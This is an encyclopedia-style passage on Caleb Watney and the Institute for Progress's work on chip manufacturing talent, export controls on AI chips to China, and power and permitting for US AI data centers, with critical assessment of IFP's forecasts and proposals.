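# Caleb Watney and the Institute for Progress on AI Chips, Export Controls and US Data Centers

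## Caleb Watney, the Institute for Progress and the CHIPS and Science Act

Caleb Watney is an American technology policy analyst and a co-founder of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C. IFP studies how the United States could speed up scientific and industrial progress, and much of its recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI) hardware. Its researchers want the country to make more of its own chips, build AI data centers at home, and keep the best AI chips out of China. Watney and Alec Stapp ran IFP together until 2026. Watney's colleagues signed nearly all of IFP's papers on these subjects, so its positions are not necessarily his.

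Watney has a master's degree in economics from George Mason University, where he was also a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He then moved to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, and later became director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to the moderate wing of the Democratic Party. He and Stapp founded IFP in 2021. According to IFP's *Caleb Watney* page, he oversaw its teams on metascience (how governments fund and organize research), high-skilled immigration and emerging technology. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July 2026 that he had joined the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where his role includes running its work on US AI policy. He remains on IFP's board.

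Watney's new employer, Coefficient Giving, has also provided much of IFP's funding. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* (2021) records that it recommended a grant of $2,215,000 during IFP's founding period, and its *Institute for Progress General Support* (2023) records three more grants totaling $9,341,660 over three years. The EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* page lists other early backers: Emergent Ventures, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive whom a jury later convicted of fraud. On its *Team* page, IFP also thanks the Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations and Arnold Ventures, and says it accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments. That rule matters because Nvidia and the companies that build data centers stand to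 gain or lose billions of dollars from the policies discussed here. Foundation money is not neutral either, since Open Philanthropy had a grant program on the risks of advanced AI well before IFP wrote about chips.

Watney's name is rare on IFP's hardware work because others there cover it. Tim Fist, Saif Khan, Georgia Adamson and Tao Burga write about AI chips, including whether to sell them to China and how to stop smugglers. Fist, Arnab Datta and Brian Potter write about power and data centers, for which IFP has proposed "Special Compute Zones" with faster permits. The teams Watney oversaw included immigration but not infrastructure, and he came to argue about chip factories through immigration.

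### Chips, compute and the rules on selling them

AI models run on processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. Two successive generations of its chips come up constantly in the policy debate: Hopper, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, and Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them for Nvidia in factories called fabs, most of which are in Taiwan. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run a model. A developer with more compute can generally train better models and serve more users, so governments have come to treat the chips as strategic goods.

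Export controls are rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government license to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them for goods with both civilian and military uses.

BIS first barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rule a year later. On December 2, 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, as the technology policy podcast ChinaTalk reported the next day. President Biden's last rule, issued in January 2025, capped how many chips many other countries could buy, but by May the Trump administration was moving to revoke it, according to Fortune (2025). Policy toward China then loosened. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 there in return for a 15% payment, which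 Schneider (2025) discusses in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart*. It later allowed sales of the stronger H200 under license terms that are hard to audit once the chips are in China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In June 2026 BIS went beyond hardware and directed the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

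### Watney's own statements on export controls

Watney has said little in public about chips, export controls or data centers. IFP's page for him lists a dozen publications, and none has any of these topics in its title. His chapter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025) is about new ways to fund science. His direct comments on export controls are mainly in two submissions to the federal government, made nearly five years apart.

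The first predates the chip controls. In late 2018 BIS asked the public how it should control "emerging technologies", including AI, and Watney (2019), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, advised caution. His main reason was that developers all over the world built their AI on American software libraries and cloud services. He thought this gave the United States a kind of soft power, because applications take on some of the assumptions of the platforms they are built on. China's surveillance of the Uighurs showed that those assumptions were not universal. He expected controls on AI software, or on who could work at American firms, to send business to foreign platforms and so weaken the American position over time, even if the target country suffered more at first.

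He also argued that specialized AI chips depended on foundries in Taiwan and China, and that large companies could withstand trade instability or bring production home, while startups could not. If BIS did find controls necessary for national security, he wanted it to keep them "narrowly tailored". The Commerce Department received more than 200 responses. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (Schwarber, 2019) described similar warnings from scientific societies, universities and industry groups.

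By October 2023 the chip controls were in place, and Watney worried that China might get around them. Watney (2023), in *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*, told a House committee that theft of AI models could undo the "tremendous policy investment" the country had made in export controls. The controls aim to stop China from training state-of-the-art models, but a trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without needing the chips that produced it. Watney cited an admission by Anthropic's chief executive that the company could not stop a government determined to steal its weights. He asked Congress to fund research on "confidential computing", which would keep weights encrypted during training and use, so that a thief would need access to the physical machine. He also supported a public pool of compute for academics, who could not afford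 the hardware that industry used.

These two texts are weak evidence of a change of view. The 2019 comments cover a broad list of technologies and focus mostly on software and talent. A ban on a few top-end processors might well have passed Watney's test of narrow tailoring. But neither document argues for the chip controls on their merits, and Watney's colleagues wrote the detailed case that IFP later made for them.

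### The talent argument

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, prompted Watney to argue at more length about chip manufacturing. In the act, Congress appropriated $52 billion for domestic semiconductor manufacturing and research, according to the American Institute of Physics' *CHIPS and Science Act* summary.

Watney discussed the law with Adam Thierer of R Street in a Federalist Society podcast, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *The CHIPS Act, Immigration, and the Innovation Economy*. They seem to have recorded it in the summer of 2023, since Watney mentions *Oppenheimer* as a recent film and jokes about Twitter's new name. He begins with what economists see as the inputs to innovation: funding, urban clusters of inventive people, a culture that rewards ambition, and talent. He argues that the United States has about 4 percent of the world's population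 and so, by chance of birth, about 4 percent of its potential geniuses, and that the rest have to come from abroad. He adds that a few people can do most of the important work in a field. He recalls, warning that his figures are rough, that German physics departments lost 15 to 20 percent of their physicists to Nazi persecution, but that those physicists had accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the citations.

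Chipmaking is an extreme case of the same thing. Very few people know how to build and run a cutting-edge fab, and their knowledge is largely tacit: an experienced engineer can do the work but cannot fully write down how. A company that received the blueprints for a chip, or for a whole factory, would still lack this knowledge, which moves between countries when the engineers do. Money and visas are therefore complements. The subsidy pays for buildings and machines, but without engineers who have run such machines before, some of it will go to factories that open late or run badly. Watney told Thierer he was "quite concerned" that much of the money would be wasted unless the country recruited hard abroad.

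Watney's evidence is China, which spent billions over a decade trying to copy Taiwan's chip industry and, as he saw it in 2023, had largely failed because it lacked tacit knowledge. This evidence is weaker than it seems because China hired thousands of experienced engineers from Taiwan, as Ozimek and O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, point out. China also could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, so its record cannot show how much of the failure was due to missing know-how. Taiwan's own history is better evidence that know-how moves with people. Ozimek and O'Brien write that when TSMC started, most of its executives had worked in the United States for Motorola, Intel or Texas Instruments.

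In his 2023 testimony, Watney did welcome one of the law's research provisions, which let the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the standards agency NIST make research agreements outside the usual grant and contract rules. But he expected both agencies to use this power timidly unless Congress pushed them. Funding was the larger problem because Congress had only recommended higher science budgets, which later appropriations would have to supply. For fiscal 2024, the law authorized $15.6 billion for NSF and Congress provided $9.1 billion, according to the Baker Institute's *Put the Science (and Education) Back in CHIPS and Science*.

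### The provision that Congress dropped

IFP made its case in May 2022, before the law passed, when the House and Senate were about to reconcile their versions of the bill. *Semiconductor Investments Won’t Pay Off If Congress Doesn’t Fix the Talent Bottleneck* (Neufeld, 2022) pointed out that both versions had $52 billion for chips, but only the House bill had Section 80303. That section exempted people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) from the annual caps on green cards (permanent residence permits). People with STEM master's degrees would also qualify if they worked in a critical industry such as chip fabrication. Each would pay $1,000 toward STEM scholarships and training for low-income Americans.

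Neufeld, who leads IFP's immigration work, based the case on the share of workers who were already foreign-born. Of the people with advanced STEM degrees in American semiconductor manufacturing, 63 percent were born abroad, compared with 50 percent across the defense industrial base. In the somewhat broader electronic components industry, 75 percent of PhDs and 60 percent of master's graduates were foreign-born, according to census survey data for 2015 to 2019. He also relied on estimates from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the subsidies would create tens of thousands of jobs and that immigrants would probably have to fill thousands of them. CSET expected engineering jobs to grow by 19 percent over a decade and lower-skilled jobs by about 11 percent.

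The 63 percent figure shows that the industry depends on immigrants, but it does not measure a shortage or separate those who learned their trade in a foreign fab from those who came as students and stayed. If hands-on experience is scarce, the people to recruit are veterans of TSMC and Samsung, whatever their degrees. But Section 80303 selected people by degree, and Watney himself describes it as close to stapling a green card to an American diploma. Neufeld quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that new graduates of American universities often cannot "hit the ground running". CSET's recommendation, a special visa for workers with long experience in chip manufacturing, better fits the argument that experience is scarce.

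Ozimek and O'Brien proposed a "Chipmaker's Visa" in September 2023. The government would auction 2,500 visas to chip companies and their suppliers every quarter for ten years. A worker would need a job offer above a salary floor but no particular degree, and could move to another firm in the industry. No company could buy more than 25% of the visas offered in a year.

Section 80303 was dropped in conference, for what Watney calls "weird behind the scenes political reasons" that he does not specify. He says the House had adopted the exemption on a party-line vote, with Democrats in favor. More broadly, he says the parties had switched positions. For years some Republicans would have accepted skilled immigration on its own, while Democrats held out for comprehensive reform. By 2022 Democrats were willing to take it separately, but Republicans wanted border measures in exchange. Congress was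 later more willing to remove other obstacles. In 2024 it exempted many subsidized fabs from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which can apply to a private factory that receives federal money.

### Training at home, or no subsidies at all

One answer to Watney is that the country could train its own engineers, which hardly anyone in this debate rejects as a long-run plan. CSET recommends it, and O'Brien (2025), in *Securing Talent for CHIPS Act Success*, calls it the main way to build the workforce eventually. The dispute is about the first several years. Building a fab takes less time than training an experienced process engineer, and trainees need someone to learn from. Ozimek and O'Brien add that students will not prepare for careers in an industry that is failing to grow, so waiting for domestic graduates could delay the jobs that would attract them. They also note that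 roughly two-thirds of US graduate students in the relevant fields are foreign-born, so even the supply of US-trained engineers depends on visas.

This seems right about the timing, but the size of the gap is more doubtful. Employers gain from a larger pool of applicants whether or not a shortage exists, and O'Brien concedes that shortage estimates "deserve real scrutiny". He and Ozimek also note that chipmakers compete for engineers with software companies that pay well. To that extent, higher wages would ease the shortage, but they would also make American fabs even more expensive to run.

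Others objected to the subsidies themselves. Reason's *America Needs More Foreign STEM Talent To Produce Semiconductors*, from August 2022, called them "ill-advised" while agreeing with Neufeld about visas. Thierer told Watney he had expected the government to waste the money by backing the wrong companies, and was surprised to hear that it might be wasted first for lack of workers. Intel's troubles look more like the failure Thierer expected. In March 2024 the company announced that it would receive up to $8.5 billion from the program. A few months later it was cutting costs by $10 billion and laying off staff on a large scale, which suggests that finding engineers was not its main problem. American Compass' *Chipping Away*, a defense of industrial policy, dismissed the critics who seized on Intel's troubles and held that the program as a whole was "getting the job done". In 2025 the government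 turned subsidy money into a shareholding in Intel, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America Incorporated* (2025) called unprecedented.

### Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix is the best available check on the talent argument, because both IFP authors used it as their example. Neufeld wrote in May 2022 that the $12 billion project was already months late because of a shortage of engineers. By August, Reason was reporting a six-month delay, "due in part" to labor. A year later, Watney cited a Wall Street Journal report of a further delay of "a year or two" and said it confirmed IFP's warning.

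TSMC's 2023 delay only partly supported the case for a green card exemption for people with advanced degrees. Mark Liu, the company's chairman at the time, blamed the delay on a shortage of workers skilled in installing fab equipment, who are mostly technicians and specialist tradespeople. The exemption would have done little for them, and a law passed in August 2022 could hardly have produced many new residents by the following summer anyway. The Chipmaker's Visa, with a salary floor low enough to admit pipefitters, would have come closer to addressing the shortage.

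The plant began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. Congress had not created a visa for chip workers in the meantime, and O'Brien was still asking for one in April 2025. So the strong version of the warning, that the money would be wasted without new immigration law, turned out to be wrong for this factory.

The theory behind it, Watney's account of tacit knowledge, did better. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees at the site had come from Taiwan. TSMC got its fab running by moving people who already knew how to do the work, much as the theory would suggest, and it brought them in on existing visas. CSET had expected the company to try this. TSMC could do it because it already employed thousands of experienced engineers in Taiwan. An American chipmaker that wants to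 hire one of them usually has to enter the lottery for H-1B visas, the main temporary permit for skilled workers. O'Brien reports that nearly half a million applicants competed for 85,000 places for fiscal 2025.

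## Compute in America: power, permits and security for data centers

The CHIPS and Science Act paid for chip factories, but AI chips also need buildings to run in and a great deal of electricity. IFP took up that problem in *Compute in America*, a three-part series whose goals were to build AI data centers in the United States, power them with new energy technologies, and protect the models inside them from theft. Watney is not a named author on any of the parts. Brian Potter wrote the first in June 2024, and Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, which appeared in October 2024 and early 2025.

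### From racks to gigawatts

Potter starts with the building in *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), describing tens of thousands of computers stacked in racks. All the electricity they use turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove as fast as the computers produce it. A large data center can draw 100 megawatts (MW), about as much as 75,000 homes. An ordinary rack uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, a rack of Nvidia's H100 chips can use more than 40, and a rack of its newer GB200 system uses 120. Conventional air cooling can handle racks that use 20 or 30 kilowatts, or perhaps 50 with extra equipment. AI data centers therefore need heavier wiring and liquid piped around the chips, and Meta canceled several data center projects to redesign them.

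Potter argues that data centers have already made most of the efficiency gains that once held down their power use. Largely because operators wasted less power on cooling, American data centers used about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2007, while internet traffic worldwide grew more than twentyfold. That history supported people who doubted alarming power forecasts. But the best data centers already spend only about a tenth of their power on anything but computing, and the computation behind leading models was growing four- to sevenfold a year. Potter also points out that a company can build a data center in a year or two, but power lines and plants take much longer, and utilities hesitate to build them for a customer who may leave early.

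Fist and Datta extended the trend to 2030 in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, which the Institute for Progress published in October 2024. They estimated that training compute grows about fivefold a year. A developer can meet some of that growth without more chips. Using each chip perfectly would cut the number needed by a factor of 2.5, and training for longer would cut it by another factor of 4.4. Training can be extended to about 14 months, after which the developer would do better to wait for improved chips and software. Together, these savings come to a factor of 11, which fivefold annual growth uses up in 18 months. After that, the training cluster, the group of networked chips that trains a model, has to get bigger. They expected the largest clusters of 2030 to contain about a million chips and draw 5 gigawatts (GW), as much as several nuclear plants produce. OpenAI's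 GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly took about 30 MW to train.

They estimated that power demand from the world's AI data centers could grow by more than 130 GW by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. They concluded that, on current trends, most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad. But 130 GW is the highest of five estimates in the paper. Assuming more efficient cooling lowers it to 105 GW. Two estimates based on the research firm SemiAnalysis give 90 and 78 GW by 2028, and Goldman Sachs expected about 20 GW by 2030. On the Goldman figure, American growth could cover the whole world's new AI demand if other industries didn't also want the electricity. The comparison also treats the 30 GW as fixed, although power companies build more when rich customers are waiting.

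### Why the chips need firm power

Much of the energy argument rests on a calculation in the third part, *Special Compute Zones*. A data center built around H100s cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year if the hardware lasts four years. An H100 draws 700 watts at its peak. Fist and Datta assume that it averages 80 percent of that and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, so the average total is also 700 watts per chip. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs $552 per chip, about 5 percent of the yearly hardware cost.

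An owner who switched the chip off half the time would save $276 and waste more than $5,600 of hardware. So owners run their chips day and night and need firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock. Solar and wind can supply it only with enough batteries. Because electricity costs so little compared with the chip, doubling its price would hardly matter to an owner, so these companies mostly want speed from energy policy.

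The grid is slow. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the length of new line that American companies add each year fell from 4,000 miles in 2013 to around 500 a decade later. Fist and Datta therefore favored behind-the-meter generation, in which a data center gets its power from a plant on its own site and does not wait for a grid connection. Every source of firm power had its own obstacle:

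- **Gas** was the quickest, with efficient plants taking as little as three years to build. But GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A gas plant can also take 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it serves last about four.
- **Coal** plants with 35 GW of capacity were due to retire by the end of 2029. Owners could keep them open, but they pollute heavily and could not power the whole buildout.
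- **Nuclear** plants have become slow and expensive to build. The Vogtle plant in Georgia was seven years late and $17 billion over budget. A plan for small modular reactors, which factories would largely prefabricate, collapsed when the developer NuScale asked Utah utilities to pay about 50 percent more for the power.
- **Geothermal** plants that fracture hot rock could borrow crews and rigs from the oil industry. Three wells can supply about 10 MW, so 5 GW would take 1,500 wells, far fewer than drillers sink in a single major shale region in five years. But Fervo, a leading company, had shown only 3.5 MW, and plenty of rigs is no guarantee that the wells will perform.

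### The bargain

Fist and Datta proposed that the government create Special Compute Zones, areas where companies could quickly build computing clusters of at least 5 GW. Training clusters can go wherever there is power, unlike data centers that serve users, which work best near those users. The government could therefore choose federal land, old coal sites, land around nuclear plants or sites with geothermal potential. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign governments.

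Watney had raised the same theft problem with Congress in 2023. Fist and Datta argue that companies underinvest in security because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public, and because a company that slows down to secure its systems may lose ground to competitors that do not. If every company had to meet the same standard to get power, none would fall behind by meeting it. Fist and Datta aimed for a level of security that could withstand routine operations by the most capable states. The scheme's weakness is that it binds only companies that need the zones, so a company that can find a gigawatt in Texas without federal help has no reason to accept the condition.

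The plan had five parts, all of which Fist and Datta thought the president could carry out under existing powers. An "AI data center czar" would coordinate the agencies, which would list suitable federal land and old energy sites that could be upgraded with Energy Department loans.

Building on federal land triggers review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Categorical exclusions exempt types of work with little environmental effect from lengthy review, and they covered more than 99.5 percent of federal highway projects in fiscal 2022. Fist and Datta wanted agencies to make more use of them, for early work such as design and buying materials. A reactor developer may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the review ends and a federal loan can pay out. An exclusion would let some of the loan arrive sooner.

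The most aggressive tool was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in industry for national defense. Under Title I, the president could make manufacturers fill data centers' orders for turbines and transformers before other orders. That would shorten the wait for data centers but lengthen it for other buyers, because prioritizing orders does not increase manufacturing capacity. Title III allows loans and purchase agreements "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta think this clause might let the government waive some NEPA reviews and even override local zoning. They concede that projects under the act have gone through NEPA review until now, so a waiver would probably be challenged in court.

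Finally, companies would follow existing federal security standards, and the government would help them exceed those standards. Intelligence agencies would stage attacks on the data centers to find weak points and help screen staff and shipments, and federal laboratories would research how to make hardware more secure.

### Biden's order and Trump's

President Biden had already signed an order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on January 14, 2025. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites to lease for AI data centers. Fist and Datta thought this was a good start, but they criticized the order for offering land without a full plan to speed up permits or address the turbine shortage, for insisting on clean energy, and for setting security requirements that were too weak.

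The order's text supports the complaint about clean energy. Companies leasing the sites had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and gas counted only if at least 90 percent of the carbon dioxide was captured. The complaint about security is less convincing. Biden required leaseholders to follow government standards for digital, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights, which is close to the bargain IFP wanted. Fist and Datta's own plan also began with existing standards that they considered inadequate against the best attackers. They later discussed the subject on ChinaTalk's *Energy* episode with Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the order.

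They asked President Trump for a new order. On July 23, 2025, he revoked Biden's order and signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). At the same time, the White House released its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations for federal agencies. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) noted that many of the plan's data center recommendations also appear in the order.

| Fist and Datta's proposal | What the Trump administration did in July 2025 |
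|---|---|
| NEPA exclusions | Adopted. The order also presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review |
| Federal land | Adopted, including land on military bases |
| Help with financing | Adopted in principle: loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Gas and other firm power | Adopted. The order covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants |
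| Defense Production Act | Not in the order |
| Infrastructure czar | Not in the order |
| Security in return for help | Not in the order |

Trump kept most of the help for data centers but dropped the condition that their owners meet a security standard. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of demand or if its sponsor commits $500 million. The Action Plan did call for high-security data centers, but for the military and intelligence agencies, according to Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025). The government has since taken some steps on security for private companies, though these are much weaker than a condition on a permit. By August 2026, the standards agency NIST had drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centers, with basic recommendations, and Trump had directed agencies to form security partnerships with industry,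 according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

There is little evidence that IFP shaped these texts. In March 2025, it responded to the White House's request for comments on the plan. That submission, Institute for Progress (2025), repeated the case for Special Compute Zones and also proposed a pilot high-security data center. But more than 10,000 others responded too, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* found that the plan took up many of their recommendations. Anthropic also proposed faster permits and the use of federal land, and WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's new AI plan leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas* counted easier data center construction among the "familiar tech lobby pitches" in the plan. IFP's submission allowed the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so the lack of a credit doesn't show whether the plan drew on it.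 The table is better evidence, since it shows that Trump adopted what the industry also wanted and left out the security condition, the most distinctive part of IFP's proposal. IFP may still have helped with details, but the policy would probably have looked much the same without it.

### Electricity bills, pollution and local control

The most widely shared objection is that households will pay for the data centers' electricity. A utility that builds lines and plants for a new data center may spread the cost over all its customers, and a data center that buys the output of an existing plant leaves everyone else to find replacement power. Fist and Datta acknowledged the second problem in 2024, when opponents of Amazon's nuclear-powered data center were raising it in a legal challenge. They in effect proposed adding new plants, with technology companies sharing the risk. This works if the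 new plants arrive with the data centers, but much less well if the company leaves while the utility is still paying for the equipment. Potter described one remedy, an Ohio utility's proposal to make data centers pay for 90 percent of the power they request whether or not they use it.

Biden's order required companies on federal sites to pay the full cost of the infrastructure they needed. Trump's has no such requirement, but concern about electricity bills is bipartisan. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, finds no evidence that data centers are yet a major cause of higher household rates but wants protections for customers now. That finding could be true nationally but wrong in particular places. When Potter wrote, data centers bought 24 percent of the power that Virginia's main utility sold. Federal regulators have since ordered all six regional grid operators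 to justify or reform their rules for connecting such large customers.

Gas also pollutes, which Fist and Datta accept for the sake of speed. They expect carbon capture, geothermal and small reactors to take over later. Their own reasoning about costs suggests this could take a long time, because a company that has already paid for a gas plant will compare only the cost of running it with the full cost of building something new. They also reassure readers that an exclusion from NEPA leaves laws such as the Clean Water Act in force. But in his order Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to change its rules under that act and the Clean Air Act to speed up these projects. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* described the Action Plan as "chipping away at environmental protections".

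IFP's Fist and Datta openly recommended federal land partly because local authorities have little say there. Their argument is that a few neighbors can block something the whole country needs, and they cite a transmission line that needed approval from 1,700 landowners. One objection is that the neighbors live with the noise and fumes while the benefits go elsewhere. Using old coal and nuclear sites would reduce the conflict, since people there already live beside a power plant. The administration has not gone as far as Fist and Datta's reading of the Defense Production Act would allow. In March 2026 it asked Congress to override some state AI laws but leave state zoning powers in place.

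In 2026 some opponents called for a moratorium on new data centers. Singapore paused construction from 2019 to 2022, and Dublin has a moratorium until 2028. Potter expected such local limits to push builders toward places with spare power. A national moratorium would push them abroad, the outcome IFP most wanted to avoid. The best argument for a pause is that it would give regulators time to decide who pays for the grid before companies build, but a rule like the Ohio utility's could settle that question without stopping construction.

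### The forecasts in late 2026

The fear that most of the buildout would go abroad looks wrong so far. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy wrote in *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the United States "currently dominates the buildout". They put the year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, about 2 percent of the country's economic output, though some of that money goes to sites overseas. One reason for the American lead is that the power shortage IFP saw in America is worse in most of the countries that might have taken its data centers. A further 30 GW of demand would equal about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

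Little of the construction is due to federal policy. The Wilson Center's review found that two data center projects, in Virginia and Ohio, had entered the government's fast-track permitting program by late August 2026, and that the Energy Department had selected four federal sites. It found no completed data centers, no new power and no measurably shorter waits that it could attribute to the Action Plan. Companies have built mostly on private land with whatever power they could get, which suggests that Fist and Datta underestimated how much companies could build with money alone.

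Some observers now think that the supply of chips limits growth more than power does. Fist and Datta noted shortages of advanced memory and chip packaging in 2024 but set them aside because they affect data centers in every country. That is reasonable for predicting where companies will build, but the shortages matter more for estimating total power demand. Fist and Datta's figure of 130 GW assumes that chip production grows by 50 percent a year, and slower growth would mean less demand for power. The cost calculation also supports the view that chips are the tighter limit, because companies that spend so little on power relative to chips can afford expensive generators to get around the grid.

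But power remains a constraint. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, from the investor newsletter ambitioncapital, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he had chips in storage because he lacked powered buildings to put them in. The Wilson Center reports that industry leaders still describe energy as a growing bottleneck. Chip production can limit how much computing capacity the world builds, while the power supply determines where that capacity goes and how soon it runs.

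## Whether to sell advanced AI chips to China

China has several times the electricity generating capacity of the United States but makes few advanced AI chips, so its AI companies are short of chips rather than power. In late 2025 the Trump administration was considering whether to sell China better ones, and IFP published two reports by Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist on what would happen if it did. Both reports opposed the sales. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published in October, covered the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia was planning for the Chinese market. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published on December 7, covered the H200, the best chip of the older Hopper generation.

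IFP also opposed sales of a weaker chip, the H20. *The H20 Problem* called on BIS to block it because it was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at running trained models, known as inference.

### Half the chip at half the price

In August 2025 President Trump suggested that he might let China buy a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. IFP objected that halving a chip's performance achieves little if the price also halves. The flagship B300 has two processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, and would cost about half as much. But a training cluster contains thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could buy twice as many. Both reports therefore compare the performance per dollar of whole clusters.

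Using twice as many chips does cost something extra. IFP took the cost of a typical training cluster to be 71 percent servers, 19 percent networking and 10 percent energy. It estimated that a B30A server would cost 55 percent as much as a B300 server, so two would cost 1.1 times as much. Networking would cost twice as much, because there would be twice as many chips to connect, and energy about 0.8 times as much. Together:

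0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

IFP rounds this to a premium of about 20 percent. For the H200, it found a premium of about 50 percent, because matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, each of which rents for 55 percent as much, and the extra servers need more networking and power. IFP expected the Chinese government to cover at least part of the premium in either case.

These are rough estimates. Nvidia had not released the B30A, so IFP took its specifications from press reports and guessed the server price from the H20's price. But the argument doesn't depend on precise figures, because a company that can't get enough chips will pay much more than the usual price for them.

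### The compute advantage

To add up different chips, IFP converted them into B300-equivalents based on their processing performance, so a B30A counts as half a B300. It estimated that American chip companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, including chips that TSMC makes for them in Taiwan. IFP first estimated Nvidia's output at 4.34 million, assuming that the stock of installed Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during the year. It then divided Nvidia's output by 63 percent, the company's share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, to get the total.

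For China, IFP had two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents. It averaged them and added half as much again for other Chinese designers, which gives 167,000. American firms buy about 75 percent of American chips, and firms in partner countries buy the rest. If no American chips reach China, the compute advantage is therefore:

6,890,000 × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

This ratio of 31 counts only the new chips of a single year and shows where the totals would be heading under a perfectly enforced ban. The existing American lead is smaller. For AI supercomputers already running in 2025, IFP cites a lead of about five to one, and Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the compute advantage at around ten to one.

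The ratio also depends heavily on the figure for Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis expected that output to fall by more than half in 2026, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two-thirds. Using only the lower forecast gives a ratio of 56, and using only the higher one gives 22.

Suppose Nvidia sells China 26 percent of the chips it planned to make, matching China's share of its revenue before the 2022 controls. That is 16 percent of all American AI chips, or 1.13 million B300-equivalents. China's total rises from 167,000 to 1.3 million, and the American advantage falls to 4x. If chipmakers can't expand production to fill the Chinese orders, each chip sold to China is one fewer for other buyers, and the advantage falls to 3.3x.

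| Sales to China in 2026 | US advantage if chipmakers can expand output | US advantage if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned chips | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned chips | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all planned US chips | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads by 1.1 to 1) |

IFP calls the Chinese lead in the last row an extreme case. That lead would require companies such as Google and Amazon, which usually rent out their chips, to sell them to China or build large data centers there. Two other scenarios cover smuggling, which alone would cut the US advantage under a ban to 11 or 12.

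Even the case that IFP calls conservative involves selling about 2.3 million B30As, which would cost around $50 billion at the reported price. Chinese demand on that scale is believable, since Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $35 billion of weaker Nvidia graphics cards. Because China makes so few chips itself, even a tenth of those B30A sales would cut the ratio from 31 to about 18.

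### FP4, FP8 and the H200

Comparing the H200 with Blackwell chips is harder because the two generations support different number formats. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, 8 bits (a format called FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). Shorter numbers make calculations faster but less accurate. Blackwells can calculate in FP4, while Hoppers and Huawei's chips can go no lower than 8 bits. A B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, so its value depends on whether developers can use FP4 without making their models worse. In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4, and the industry experts it consulted considered the question open.

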